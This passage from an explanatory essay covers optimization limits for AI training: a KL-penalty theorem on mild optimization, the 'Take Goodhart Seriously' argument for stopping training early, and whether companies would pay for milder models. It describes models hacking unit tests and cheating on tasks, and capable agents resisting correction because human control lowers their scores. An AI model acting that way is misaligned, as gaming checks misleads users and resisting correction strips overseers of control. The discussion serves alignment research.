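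### Is there a right amount of optimization?

Marklund and colleagues also proved a more hopeful result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. They add a KL penalty that keeps the agent close to a random choice among the best uninformed policies. A number $\lambda$ sets the optimization pressure by weighting the proxy reward. If some of the starting policies are truly better than others, then for any limit on information, there is a proxy reward within the limit and a value of $\lambda$ for which the agent does better than $V_0$.

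The proof constructs a suitable proxy by adding random noise to a small multiple of the true reward. Because the noise is independent of the true reward, selecting a little for the proxy favours better policies on average. The proof shows that the true reward at first changes at a rate equal to the average covariance between the proxy and true rewards under the starting policy, which is positive for this proxy.

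Other proxies may not have this property. On the hard coding task, passing the tests was negatively correlated with the true reward, so even the slightest optimization makes the average result worse, and it is best not to optimize at all.

The theorem also doesn't show how to choose $q$ or $\beta$ for a given proxy, how large the guaranteed gain will be (it could be tiny), or how much pressure would turn it into a loss. It still supports the idea behind mild optimization.

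Neither result settles whether today's models are dangerous. Developers often stop reinforcement learning early and release models with frozen weights, and Marklund and colleagues note that such models don't explicitly optimize an objective when people use them. The paper leaves open whether the models still behave as if they did, and Turner and Yudkowsky disagree about this.

### The case for a limit without a known threshold

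If nobody can locate the danger point, that may be a reason to stop training early. Maier, Maier and David (2025) argued in *Take Goodhart Seriously* for a "principled limit" on the optimization of general-purpose AI. They agree with Turner that training doesn't produce a model that simply maximizes its stated objective. Models have limited capacity, training data are finite, and the search for the best weights is imperfect.

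Maier and colleagues draw nearly the opposite conclusion from this gap than Turner does. Turner thinks researchers should stop looking for objectives that would be safe to maximize and concentrate on what training builds inside the model. Maier and colleagues think the gap means even a perfect objective wouldn't reliably produce the intended model. The objective is also imperfect, because nobody can write down everything that people want.

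More optimization can become useless or harmful if extreme errors are common enough, as with catastrophic Goodhart. Nobody can measure the true goal well enough to know in advance whether errors are that common. Maier and colleagues consider the harmful case a plausible default, since a complex objective leaves many ways to go wrong. In that case, they expect capable agents to resist correction, because human control gets in the way of high scores. They would therefore stop training early enough to leave a safety margin, or restrict the model's capacity.

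The mathematical results they rely on hold for particular families of distributions, and not knowing which case applies doesn't show that the worst one is likely. Their proposal is also hard to apply, because nobody can calculate a safety margin from an unknown threshold. Developers can sometimes notice after passing the threshold, as Gao and colleagues did when their gold model's score began to fall. Noticing afterwards is good enough for hacked unit tests, which developers can discard, but not for a loss of control that they can't reverse. The argument for an early limit is therefore much stronger for very capable agents than for ordinary coding models.

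### Who would pay for a milder model?

*Can we just make it lazy?* predicts that competition will keep companies from making lazy AI systems, because users don't want a system that is lazy about their requests and companies want it to think as well as possible. OpenAI's response to its persistent model is consistent with this. The company describes persistence as what makes such models useful, and it chose to add training and supervision without announcing any limit on effort. Its first safeguards were deliberately conservative, and it then adjusted them to interrupt users less often while trying not to weaken them.

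But companies do accept some restraints that put them at a disadvantage. OpenAI gave up the use of a capable model for a time and later shelved a release. Some forms of mildness also save money, since shorter training runs and caps on answer length use less computing power. Companies are most likely to reject measures that make a model look worse than its competitors on every hard task in order to protect against a rare failure that few customers will ever see.

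Whether a mild model can compete depends largely on what customers can measure. Suppose that out of 100 tasks, a mild model passes the tests on 90, always honestly, while a competitor passes on 95 but cheats on 10 of them. The competitor solves only 85 tasks, but customers who compare pass rates will choose it. If they can detect the cheating, the mild model is the better product and its developer loses nothing by the restraint. Better measurement wouldn't help with the task that the reference policy solves once in a million attempts. A strict limit on optimization means giving up most of the successes on that task, and a developer who is alone in accepting the limit leaves them to its competitors.
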